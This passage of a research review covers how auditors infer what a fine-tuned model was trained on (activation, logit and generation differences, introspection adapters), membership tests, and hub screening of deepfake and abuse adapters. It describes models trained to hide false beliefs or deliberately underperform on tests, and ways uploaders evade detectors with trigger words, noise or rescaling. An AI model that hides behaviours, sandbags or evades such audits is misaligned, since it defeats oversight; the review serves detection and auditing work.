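| Activation differences and five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Chat with both models, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The differences therefore helped a great deal with the topic but much less with the details. All 33 models had an unusual objective, so these grades don't show how often the agent would invent one for an ordinary fine-tune.

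Developers often publish a model both before and after its chat training, and an auditor may not know which version the uploader fine-tuned. Minder and colleagues repeated the test on ten of the false-fact models, comparing them with the version from before chat training. The differences now also included all the effects of chat training, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. This helps auditors, but Minder and colleagues take it as a sign that these fine-tunes are unrealistically easy to read.

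One of the 33 models was trained only on lists of numbers that other researchers had designed to give it a preference for cats. The agent correctly identified this preference without sending the model any prompts. But an auditor who concluded that the uploader had trained the model on text about cats would be wrong. The case is artificial, but it shows that a topic inferred from a model is direct evidence of what the model learned and only indirect evidence of what was in the training files.

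### Logit differences

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) instead compares the models' logits, the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 web texts, the method subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tune's and keeps the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks tokens by how often they were kept across the 30,000 positions. If "cake" is near the top even though the texts are about football and tax, the fine-tune probably learned something about cake. The method can detect a rise in a token that is still too unlikely to appear in the model's answers.

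Kocher and colleagues applied this to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold and hide 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. "Kotlin", a programming language, was among the top 100 tokens at 14.9% of positions, and "chocolate" at 12.5%. Kocher and colleagues report that the ranking included tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs.

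The token "chocolate" gives an investigator a useful start, but it doesn't reveal that the belief was about recipes getting higher scores if they contain chocolate. Kocher and colleagues also already had a list of 52 beliefs to match the tokens against, and with that many, general tokens such as "Tech" and "math" can easily count as hits. The results also depend on the choice of text. Colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared only when the texts were in several languages.

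If a model was fine-tuned on several subjects, the auditor can group tokens that tend to rise at the same positions. Kocher and colleagues did this for a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments. One group was about baking, another was mostly about coding, and a third group was almost entirely fragments of words in capital letters from the training documents' headings.

The same comparison can also generate text. In Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, the two models process the same text in parallel, and each new token is drawn according to

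(1 + β) × log p(fine-tune) − β × log p(base)

At the default setting of β = 1, a token's chance of being next is proportional to the square of its probability under the fine-tune, divided by its probability under the base model. Suppose that after "The", the fine-tune gives "weather" a probability of 0.20 and "FDA" 0.10, while the base model gives them 0.25 and 0.001. The fine-tune alone would produce "weather" twice as often as "FDA". The formula gives 0.20²/0.25 = 0.16 for "weather" and 0.10²/0.001 = 10 for "FDA", so the method produces "FDA" about 60 times as often as "weather". To avoid nonsense, the method considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the fine-tune's first choice.

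Brzozowski and colleagues gave each model an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "In", without the usual chat formatting. They generated 50 passages from each of the 20 false-fact models that Minder and colleagues used, and had an AI model summarise each set. For 16 of the 20 models, the summary earned an average grade of at least 4 out of 5, where a 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or procedures from the training documents. Activation differences averaged 2.42 by the same standard. An auditor can therefore sometimes recover much more than a topic, at least from a model fine-tuned on thousands of documents that repeat the same few facts.

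Brzozowski and colleagues got similar results with adapters trained on existing sets of reasoning questions. For an adapter trained on four such sets at once, the passages revealed the question format of each set. They leave a systematic study of naturally occurring text to future work.

### Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own fine-tuning. They made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each of which kept bringing up one topic, such as basketball, but only if the prompt contained a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train the adapter to make each model name its topic when asked. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers on the other 100 scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without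 it.

A second experiment used fine-tunes that were each trained on 100 invented news stories based on a single headline. A new describing adapter got these models to produce the headline, with an average score of 4.22. The headline never appeared in the training stories, so the models were accurately summarizing the stories rather than repeating text from them.

Neither describing adapter worked on the kind of fine-tune the other was trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models. A third adapter, which Goel and colleagues trained to reveal the secret codes, got none of 100 right. Every fine-tune in the topic experiment had a hidden topic, so the topic adapter was never trained to answer that there isn't one. The scores also don't show what an ordinary fine-tune would output with that adapter applied.

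Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got better transfer with a larger model and more varied training. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to produce hundreds of models with known behaviours, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or playing down fire risks. They trained a single adapter to make each model describe its own behaviour, then trained it further to make accurate descriptions more likely than invented ones.

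The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to disclose them. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. A successful investigation could therefore include nine wrong guesses, which is acceptable if somebody checks them all but not if a hub acts on each one.

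The adapter's main weakness is false reports. Shenoy and colleagues say that it often describes behaviours from its own training set that the model under test doesn't have, especially when that model is the unmodified base model. In another experiment, the adapter revealed behaviours that were already in the base model in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% for behaviours that came from later fine-tuning. So even an accurate description doesn't prove that the uploader's data caused the behaviour.

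### Narrow fine-tunes and mixed training data

Nearly all these experiments used models that researchers had trained on one narrow subject. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards cake whatever the text. When they removed this constant shift, the models became worse at predicting the training documents, and two of the three tested became better at predicting ordinary text.

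A constant lean towards cake is a disadvantage if much of the training text is about something else. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding ordinary web text to 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding 4,000 pieces of web text clearly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. In a small Llama model, the traces vanished after the smallest addition, but the model also learned the false facts less well, which explains part of the change.

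Kocher and colleagues repeated this test with cake-baking documents and a small Qwen model. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than activation differences at every mixture, even with twice as much web text as cake text, and the agent's grades were higher too. However, they tested only one family of models and used a version of the activation method that Minder and colleagues had found less effective at identifying relevant tokens.

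In many of the mixed models, adding web text also raised the logits of pornographic tokens. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contained such language or undid earlier training that had suppressed it. A hub might conclude that the uploader had used a pornographic dataset when they had only added a general sample of the web. To guard against this, an auditor could fine-tune the same base model on ordinary web text alone and see which tokens' logits rise.

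Real uploads probably fall between a model trained only on text about cakes and a general assistant. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, but they found weaker, partly readable traces in image-and-text models adapted to a particular field. A model trained only on one clinic's letters may therefore be fairly easy to read. If an uploader mixed a few hundred of those letters into a large set of general conversations, these methods would probably miss them.

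### Blind tests

In most of these studies, the researchers knew what each model had learned, even if the AI agent did not. Minder and colleagues gave their agent no hints about the subject, but they told it that there was an objective to find and that it might be hidden.

Kocher and colleagues describe two contests in which the human auditors didn't know the answer. In one, teams investigated the original model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, and some failed even after tens of hours. In the other, auditors had to work out which of five models had been trained to underperform on certain tests. Two had, and the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

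Shenoy and colleagues later applied their adapter to the two underperforming models. Some kind of deliberate underperformance came up in 33.0% of the resulting answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models without that behaviour. A single such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming. An auditor would do better to ask many questions and compare the rates, but two underperforming models are too few to show how reliable that would be. The test also wasn't blind, because Shenoy and colleagues had added underperforming models to the adapter's training set for it after finding that this improved the result.

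Neither contest required participants to identify the models' training data, which is harder than telling whether a model behaves strangely. A suitable test for a hub would give auditors real uploads with known training data, including many with nothing to find.

### Dataset size and proportions

An auditor may also want to know how much data the uploader used. Salama, Kahana and colleagues estimated this for image adapters in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024). They found that the overall magnitude of an adapter's matrices and the pattern of their singular values both depend closely on the number of training images. They built a test collection from more than 2,000 fine-tuned models, and their best classifier was off by an average of 0.36 images.

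How impressive that result is depends on the range of dataset sizes. If every dataset had between one and six images, always guessing the middle would be off by only 1.5 on average. The learning rate also affects the size of an update, as it did for the Civitai adapters, so an estimate could be much worse for a stranger's adapter trained with unusual settings. Even with an accurate count, an auditor could only check an uploader's account, for example if they claimed to have used 10 photographs and the adapter looked like one trained on 200.

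The adapters in that study were for image models, and a language model's training texts vary far more in length and repetition. For language models, WARP estimated the proportions of different kinds of text using labelled samples. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, estimate these proportions from the weights alone. They represent a model as a graph, so that reordering its hidden units makes no difference, and train a second network that takes the graph as input. The second network's error in predicting the training mixture was 25% lower than that of earlier networks of this kind, and its error in identifying which weights a fine-tune had changed was half as large. Identifying the changed weights could help when the base model is missing. Wolanowsky and colleagues describe both tasks as small-scale stand-ins for the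 real questions.

### From a topic to a source

These methods can often identify the subject or purpose of a narrow fine-tune, but they can rarely identify the specific files it was trained on. Medical vocabulary, for example, could come from stolen patient letters or from a public textbook.

It is just as hard to tell whether a model was trained on another company's outputs. Kocher and colleagues compared a base Llama model with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, and the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". These suggest that the model was trained on step-by-step reasoning, but not necessarily R1's, since other reasoning models presumably write such words too.

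Brzozowski and colleagues came closer to identifying the source of the training data. Passages from all five kinds of false-fact model repeatedly mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a cake researcher in some and a drug regulator in others. She wasn't part of the planted facts. Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had written the training documents and reused the name. Names like this could show that an AI model wrote the training data, and perhaps which one. But such invented experts are also listed as authors on 1,655 records in Zenodo, an open research archive, so their names could end up in an uploader's training data even if the uploader never used Claude.

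How often a name appears in generated text is also a poor guide to how often it appeared in the training data. Rodriguez appeared in 56% of the training documents about drug approval and 48% of the generated passages. For cake baking, she appeared in 0.5% of the documents and 49% of the passages.

Sometimes a method identifies how the training data changed a model but not what form the data took. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on nine models trained to answer harmful requests written in code. The adapter's output led to a correct description of the missing safeguards at least once for seven of the models, but it never mentioned the code for any of the nine.

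Diff Mining may be the most practical first check for a hub, particularly for abusive text, because it produces a list of tokens without generating text. Generated passages can give an investigator more detail. If they contain an unusual name or case number, a hospital can search its own records for it, and the investigator can check that the base model doesn't produce it too. An auditor who learns only the topic can still use it to decide whose records or archives to test for, using the membership and dataset tests that need a specific collection.

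## Tests of detection when the uploader hides the training data

Most of the experiments so far used models whose makers had no reason to hide anything. An uploader who expects an audit may change the training or the finished file to make the data harder to detect. How well this works probably depends on what the auditor is looking for. An adapter trained on 200 pictures of an actress would work about as well with 199, so the uploader can weaken the trace of any one picture with little loss of quality. But the adapter has to change the base model enough to draw the actress, so a trace of the subject should be harder to remove than a trace of a single picture. Most of the available measurements fit this argument, but few of them come from tests in which someone tried hard to hide the data.

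### Training choices that protect single records

Ran and colleagues tested four defences against membership inference on LoRA fine-tunes of Llama-2. An honest uploader, such as a hospital protecting its patients' privacy, might use any of them. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, offered the best balance between protection and drawbacks. A strong version lowered the best attack's AUROC from 0.765 to 0.610 on news, from 0.721 to 0.611 on conversations and from 0.775 to 0.691 on medical questions. The models still predicted new text almost as well as before.

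Leaving certain layers out of the fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15. It reduced performance moderately on the medical questions and little on the other two datasets. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made almost no difference. Differential privacy left every attack roughly at chance, but it made the models noticeably worse and training took 7 to 31 times as long.

An uploader can therefore hide single records fairly easily, but a large collection is harder to hide. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC of 0.765 without the strong dropout corresponds to a gap of 1.02 standard deviations between members and non-members, and the AUROC of 0.610 with it corresponds to a gap of 0.40. The formula for pooling records implies that, to expect a p-value of 0.001, a newspaper would need about 18 suspected training articles and 18 held-out articles without the strong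 dropout, or about 122 of each with it. Many newspapers have that many articles, but they would also need a proper held-out set.

Dropout is a standard way to stop a model from overfitting, so a weak trace is not a sign that the uploader meant to hide the training data. Ran and colleagues used a little dropout in all their ordinary fine-tunes.

### Compression and further training

People also weaken traces of training data by accident. Many compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) measured how this affects text that Pythia models had memorised in pretraining. The test gave each model the first 32 tokens of a memorised passage and counted how often it produced the next 32 exactly. At eight bits per weight, the models completed almost as many passages as before compression. In a common four-bit format, the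 largest model (one billion parameters) completed 72% as many, and its perplexity rose by only about 4%. Two smaller models completed 39% and 27% as many, but compression also made them much worse at predicting text.

Sasi concludes that larger models retain more memorised text after compression. The evidence for this trend is weak, because it comes from only three models and the middle-sized one retained the least. The results do show that failing to extract a passage from a compressed model is weaker evidence that the passage wasn't in the training data than failing to extract it from the original model.

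Membership tests can still work on moderately compressed models. *Bits for Privacy* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) found that four-bit image classifiers revealed about as much about their training images as uncompressed ones. The most extreme compression had a large effect, in one case on CIFAR-100 cutting the share of training images identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate from about 38% to 0.3%, while accuracy fell from 70% to 62%.

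Further training on other data also weakens the trace of a record. Banaei and colleagues tracked the effect of the documents they had inserted into OLMo 2's training across 24 saved versions of the model. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the run had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. But their remaining effect was about as large as that of documents inserted near the end, because the model had learned more from each document early in the run, when the training steps were larger. This fading took tens of billions of tokens, far more than a hobbyist would use.

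In a more realistic example, Banaei and colleagues put the model through the developer's full chat training, and 89% of the average effect remained. Single documents became harder to identify, with the AUROC falling from 0.767 to 0.697. For short question-and-answer posts, which had been the easiest to detect, it fell from 0.962 to 0.745. The documents that stood out most before chat training often no longer did afterwards.

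A collection remained easy to detect. Given the size of the remaining effect, an auditor would need about 21 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detection, compared with 13 before. Both figures assume that the auditor has an exact twin of the model, with the same chat training.

### Rewriting marked text

Planted marks also survive some further training. *LexiMark* (2025) marks a text by replacing some of its words. When a small Pythia model trained on marked books was then trained on trivia questions, the AUROC for detecting the books fell from 0.970 to 0.937. For unmarked books, it fell from 0.873 to 0.821.

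An uploader who rewrites the text is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues designed their invisible characters for uploaders who don't try to remove them. They also tested some general rewriting methods, and they describe the characters as "highly vulnerable" to paraphrasing. They point out that paraphrasing a whole dataset takes a lot of computing power and makes the data worse.

Marks that depend on meaning may last longer. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) tested several kinds of mark, including unusual associations between topics, such as "lattice-based attribution" and network security. The AUROC was 0.864 after complete paraphrasing, compared with 0.902 after the removal of exact duplicates. The paper attributes this to a model's ability to learn the association however it is worded. That would fit the argument about subjects, but 31% of the marks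 survived the paraphrasing and may account for some of the score.

### Hiding the subject of an image adapter

Africa and colleagues provide the best evidence on hiding a subject. Their detector classifies the strongest direction that an adapter adds to the model. They altered their apparent-age adapters by adding random noise, rescaling the weights or storing them at lower precision, then tested them with a classifier trained only on unaltered adapters. The AUROC was 0.992 before the changes and between 0.97 and 0.99 after them.

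Rescaling was certain to leave the result unchanged, because the method uses only the direction, not its strength. Random noise has no preferred direction, so it usually turns the strongest one very little. These tests show that the detector tolerates careless handling of a file, which is useful for a hub, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform against a determined uploader. Africa and colleagues don't report whether the noisiest adapters could still generate faces properly.

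Four-bit storage allows a rough comparison between records and subjects. It reduced verbatim completions by 28% to 73% in Sasi's models, but lowered the AUROC for apparent age by only 0.002. The models and tests are very different, but the results match the argument's prediction.

Africa and colleagues then tried hiding the subject of the training data. They trained 60 adapters to show faces from one age group only if the prompt contained a rare trigger word, and 60 matching adapters to show them without a trigger. The AUROC for identifying the age group was 1.00 for the adapters without a trigger and 0.83 for those with one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 even with three groups, so the improvement over chance is smaller than the paper suggests by comparing 0.83 with 0.33. Among the adapters with a trigger, the AUROC was 0.96 for the child group and 0.68 for youths.

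These results may be optimistic for a hub, whose classifier might not have trained on other hidden adapters. The paper doesn't say whether its own classifier had. A classifier could also tell the hidden adapters from the open ones perfectly, so this way of hiding a subject leaves a trace. But hobbyists use the same technique to teach a model innocent subjects, such as their own faces, so the trace alone would be a poor reason to accuse anyone.

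An uploader might also mix a little of the target material into a lot of harmless material. Africa and colleagues tested this by training adapters on unrelated pictures with some faces mixed in. When faces made up 5% to 10% of the training data, a classifier distinguished these adapters from ones trained without faces with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. The AUROC reached 1.00 when half the pictures were faces. This test measured only whether the classifier could detect faces. Detecting a small share of children's faces among adults' faces is probably harder, since the age classifier's score for "child" crossed its midpoint only when about 55% of the faces were children's.

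These results differ more for a hub that can accept few false flags than the AUROCs suggest. The last column below is a rough conversion that assumes guilty and innocent adapters have normally distributed scores with the same spread.

| Test | AUROC | Estimated share found at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, rescaling or lower precision | 0.97 to 0.99 | 63% to 83% |
| Child group hidden behind a trigger word | 0.96 | 56% |
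| Faces as 5% to 10% of the data | 0.80 to 0.88 | 13% to 25% |

Africa and colleagues also found two other evasion techniques that were "moderately effective" and withheld the details to avoid helping offenders. This was sensible, but it means the detector is less robust than it appears from the published results.

### Rescaling and Gaussian probing

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only one alteration, rescaling every layer's update to the same size. This lowered the AUROC of their raw-weight classifier from 0.920 to 0.832 but did not lower that of Gaussian probing. The paper also reports a 20% increase in the raw-weight classifier's false-positive rate.

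The increase in false positives also matters to innocent uploaders. If a popular training program started rescaling its files this way, a hub using the raw-weight classifier might suddenly flag many more harmless adapters.

Suriyakumar and colleagues treat the rescaling as harmless to the adapter's function, but multiplying different layers by different amounts would normally change the images the model generates. They don't report checking those images. The test therefore shows that the raw-weight classifier is fragile, but not that an uploader could exploit this without impairing the adapter.

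The comparison is also uneven because the researchers chose the alteration to target a known weakness of the raw-weight classifier. Gaussian probing's result is encouraging, but they didn't test the probe against an alteration designed to defeat it.

### Where the argument is weaker

A working adapter must contain the subject it was trained on in some form, but each detector measures only one form. An uploader could make a change that weakens the signal a detector uses but leaves the subject intact.

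Adding ordinary web text to the training data weakened the activation traces that Minder and colleagues relied on, and poorer learning of the false facts explained only part of the weakening. Diff Mining still found relevant words in similar mixtures, so a second detector can help when the first one fails, although an uploader could try to evade both. Developers often mix in general text to preserve a model's other abilities, so they can also weaken a trace by accident.

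Merging is a bigger gap in the evidence for image adapters, because people often combine several adapters into one. Africa and colleagues prove that the subject's direction survives merging under certain conditions, but they report no experiments with merged adapters, stacked adapters or repeated fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues excluded merging and combinations of adapters from their study. Neither study shows how much worse its detector would be on such files, even if every uploader were honest.

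### Uploaders who know the detector

The most important missing test is against uploaders who know how a detector works and adapt to it. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which looks for hidden malicious behaviour using only an adapter's weights, explicitly assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt. The two techniques that Africa and colleagues withheld may come closer to such a test, but without the details nobody else can judge how hard the team tried to defeat its own detector.

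A detector tested only on uploaders who don't try to evade it may become less accurate once a hub starts using it. Offenders whose adapters the hub rejects have a reason to change their methods, and the classifier was trained only on adapters made before they did. A hub can slow this down by keeping the trained classifier and its scores private, and by retraining it as new kinds of adapter appear. Until somebody has tested detection against uploaders who try to evade it, a hub can use flags to choose which adapters to review, but it shouldn't treat an unflagged adapter as cleared.

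Testing detectors in public could help offenders evade them. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask researchers to report weaknesses to them privately and to publish only after every current user has installed a fix, but outsiders then can't tell how many weaknesses remain. An authorised body could run private trials and publish only the overall detection and false-positive rates. It would also need to check that the altered adapters can still produce their subject, because missing one that can't isn't a detection failure. Most researchers would have to use harmless subjects, since it would be illegal for them to check a CSAM adapter's output.

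## Surveys of model hubs and what hubs can screen

A hub that screens its uploads needs a rough estimate of what share were trained on prohibited data, because the probability that a flag is correct depends on that share. None of the large surveys of hubs provides this estimate. Researchers have examined hundreds of thousands of shared models, but mostly through names, tags and file headers, which uploaders can write or edit freely.

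### What researchers counted

The most detailed survey of adapter files is by Africa and colleagues, who collected 63,288 image adapters from a large hub. They found detailed training records in only 21% of them. About 69% of the adapters were for FLUX models, 18.5% for SDXL and 4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A hub with detectors for those three families could therefore cover about nine adapters in ten.

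They also searched the detailed records for signs that an uploader had hidden a subject behind a trigger word. A rare trigger word appeared in 12.4% of these records, but hobbyists use such words for innocent subjects too. Only 22 adapters, or 0.2%, combined one with extra training on ordinary pictures, which keeps a model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent. Concealment could be more common than this, because anyone trying to hide a subject would presumably delete the record.

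In *Deepfakes on Demand*, University of Oxford researchers counted models of real people by collecting every model on Civitai tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. The researchers also looked more closely at about 2,000 deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face, and 96% of these depicted women. Some makers reported training a model on as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

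A small group of people made most of the Civitai models. *Deepfakes on Demand* found 2,804 uploaders, of whom half had shared only one celebrity model and one had shared 975. A hub that confirms one violation could therefore learn a lot by checking that person's other uploads.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected the records of 231,252 Civitai models, of which 221,304 were adapters. They classed about 15% of the adapters, roughly 33,000, as deepfakes. That is close to the Oxford figure, but both studies relied on Civitai's records, so they could have the same omissions. Civitai later deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media. Growth could explain most of the difference between 33,000 and 50,000, since users were adding nearly 2,400 celebrity models a month by the end of 2024.

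### What names and tags miss

The Oxford researchers found far fewer deepfake models on Hugging Face. They searched for image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, dropped those with few downloads, and judged the rest by their names and descriptions. Of 5,158 models, they identified 197 as deepfake models.

Seven months later, 404 Media found over 5,000 such models there. Most were probably new, because users had copied them from Civitai after it announced its ban in May 2025. But the Oxford method would have missed them anyway, since a title like "Test model" includes neither a base model nor a celebrity's name. The 5,000 figure is a minimum, because the reporter could find only the copies listed on an archive site.

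Users of that archive site can enter a deleted model's old name, link or hash and get a link to the copy on Hugging Face. They also had a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. The bland names hid the models from people searching Hugging Face for a celebrity, including the celebrity herself, but not from people who wanted to use them. Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to find the copies.

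Even a correct label doesn't show which pictures an uploader used. None of these surveys tested whether the adapters had learned what their labels claimed, and the Oxford researchers chose not to generate images, for ethical reasons. They found no Civitai models designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors, but someone who had made one probably wouldn't say so in the description. The surveys therefore give a reasonable minimum for the number of openly labelled celebrity models, but almost no information about how many adapters were trained on CSAM.

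### Rules at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's content policy, archived by ConductAtlas as *Hugging Face Content Policy*, bans any sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without explicit consent, the publication of people's private information, and content that infringes intellectual property. These rules cover what people publish and how they use it, and none requires uploaders to declare a model's training data. A model card can list datasets, but the uploader can leave that part blank.

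The rule on real people seems to have weakened. According to *Deepfakes on Demand*, the policy in December 2024 also banned "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would cover nearly every celebrity adapter. In July 2025, 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly forbade models of real people. The archived version is dated April 2025, so the company may have dropped the clause then.

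A newer Hugging Face rule covers what a model can do. The company introduced it after eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, raised concerns. Uploaders must take steps to minimise the risk that others could use their models to generate child sexual exploitation material. eSafety says the rule applies to all account holders, although ConductAtlas labels it as a duty of Australian users. Hugging Face must enforce the rule once it learns of a breach.

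Hugging Face already scans every file for security threats. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says a scan starts each time somebody changes a repository, the folder that holds a model's files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a tool that checks model files for malicious code that could run when somebody loads the model. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that its security results would also appear beside the files. An adapter trained on stolen medical records would pass all of these checks, because its weights are just numbers. But the scans show that a hub can inspect files on a large scale. Protect AI, one of the suppliers, reports in *4M Models Scanned* that it has scanned millions of models.

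Anyone can report a repository on Hugging Face, but according to its *Moderation* page, the report opens a public discussion, while reports about comments go to the moderation team. Public discussion suits a complaint about a broken file, but is a poor way to report a suspected CSAM model because it warns the uploader and tells everyone else where the model is. Copyright owners can instead email a takedown notice. If the uploader files a valid objection, the owner has 14 US business days to take legal action.

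### Rules at Civitai

Civitai used to allow models of real people as long as the sample pictures weren't suggestive. In spring 2025 it made such content harder to find and stopped users from earning money from it, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. In May it banned the models, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Under the new rule, a hub can remove a model because its title contains a celebrity's name, without having to prove sexual intent.

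*Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) describes how Civitai handled reports in the winter of 2024–25. Thorn published the company's account without checking it independently. Civitai says it removes models it has confirmed as a problem and adds each file's hash to an internal list, which automatically blocks anyone from uploading the same file again.

Users who report a model must show that it produced the offending picture. This requirement protects uploaders from baseless complaints, but it doesn't work well for CSAM, because a user can't lawfully generate the evidence. Someone who notices only a suspicious description would also have nothing to submit.

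### Enforcement

Hugging Face has often acted after journalists sent it links, but only partly. In July 2025, it removed some of the models on a reporter's list but left others up and didn't ban the most prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one account with more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of political figures. The filenames showed that the adapters were for BigLust, a model used mainly for pornography. A text search would have found these adapters, so better detectors wouldn't have solved the problem.

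In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) studied Hugging Face Spaces, which are apps that let people run models in a browser. They had a language model read the source code of up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks. Only 3% of the audited Spaces checked the output for explicit content, and none checked the user's prompt or picture.

Those figures cover only code that the apps' makers wrote, so they don't rule out other checks by Hugging Face. But for a week, Bouchaud and Semenzin also ran their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error instead of a picture. Of the 1,081 requests they collected, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of those (about 53) targeted a minor. These requests reached the researchers' apps, so Hugging Face evidently hadn't blocked them. Two days after the investigation was released, the US Congress's Joint Economic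 Committee (2026) cited it in a letter to the company.

Seven of the nine leading image-editing models that Bouchaud and Semenzin tried would undress a woman in a picture the user supplied. Such models can do this without having trained on any pictures of her, so even a perfect test of training data would miss many of the tools people use for this kind of abuse.

A hub can test directly for the ability to produce such pictures when the subject is an adult. The project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically finds Spaces with this ability. The prototype can't replace the image-free tests for CSAM.

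Hugging Face has also been inconsistent about models meant for hacking. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that the company had removed one model explicitly advertised for "offensive cyber", but that similar models remained, including others by the same uploader. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed for unauthorised access, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for that. Celebrity adapters raise the same difficulty, because the file may be allowed and only some of its uses forbidden.

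Stokel-Walker says the issue matters more since Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), who runs the AI chipmaker, announced on 3 September that it had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion, but he did not say the purchase was complete. His post lists safety among the things Nvidia could help improve but mentions no new checks on uploads. Nvidia could certainly afford at least the automatic checks described below.

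### Screening 100,000 uploads

Suppose a hub screens 100,000 adapters, of which 100 were trained on the data it is screening for, and its detector catches all 100. Both the 0.1% base rate and perfect detection are assumptions. The table also shows the results if only ten adapters were trained on that data.

| False-positive rate | False flags | Predictive value, 100 guilty | Predictive value, 10 guilty |
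| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% | 9% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% | 1% |
| 4.21% | 4,206 | 2% | 0.2% |

The false-flag counts are based on 100 guilty adapters and would hardly change with ten. At ten minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 183 hours, or between four and five working weeks, to check the 1,099 flags at a 1% rate. At a 4.21% rate, the review would take about 18 working weeks.

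The highest of these rates, which Suriyakumar and colleagues measured for innocuous FLUX.1-dev adapters, may be the most relevant because FLUX models account for about 69% of the adapters in AISI's survey. If all FLUX adapters were falsely flagged at that rate and no others were, the hub would still get about 2,890 false flags, and about 3% of its flags would be right. Lowering the false-positive rate on FLUX would therefore help a typical hub much more than improving the detector for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

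Civitai's figures allow a rough check of the assumed base rate. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports that the company said it was removing about five to ten models a month that were optimised to generate CSAM, and had blocked 400 attempts to upload such models. The models that Wagner and Cetinic counted were uploaded at an average rate of about 9,000 a month, so the removals alone would be 0.06% to 0.11% of uploads. However, Civitai could remove only the models it noticed, and a model optimised for CSAM wasn't necessarily trained on it. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, and could be quite different at another hub.

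Flagging only the adapters that two detectors both flag can greatly reduce false flags, but only if the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose the first leaves 999 false flags and the second also has a 1% false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, only about ten false flags remain, and the predictive value rises from 9% to 91%. But an adapter trained on family photographs might set off both. If the second detector also flags one in five of those 999 adapters, about 200 false flags remain and the predictive value is 33%. Requiring both flags can also miss more of the adapters that should be flagged. If each detector catches 90% of them, independently, the two together catch 81%.

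### Checks in order of cost

Comparing file hashes should come first, because it takes almost no compute and a hub can do it for every upload. The chance of two different files having the same hash is negligible, so a match shows that another hub removed the file, though not that the removal was right or that the file breaks this hub's rules. The two Putin models would match Civitai's list, for example. The list Portnoff describes is internal to Civitai, so hubs would first have to share their lists.

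An uploader can defeat this check by changing one character in the header, which changes the file's hash but not its weights. A hub could prevent this by hashing only the weights. To catch files that somebody has rescaled or saved at lower precision, it could also compare the singular vectors that Africa and colleagues use, since these hardly change. No study has tested whether these vectors can identify copies, and adapters trained on similar pictures might look like copies too. None of these comparisons would catch a newly trained adapter.

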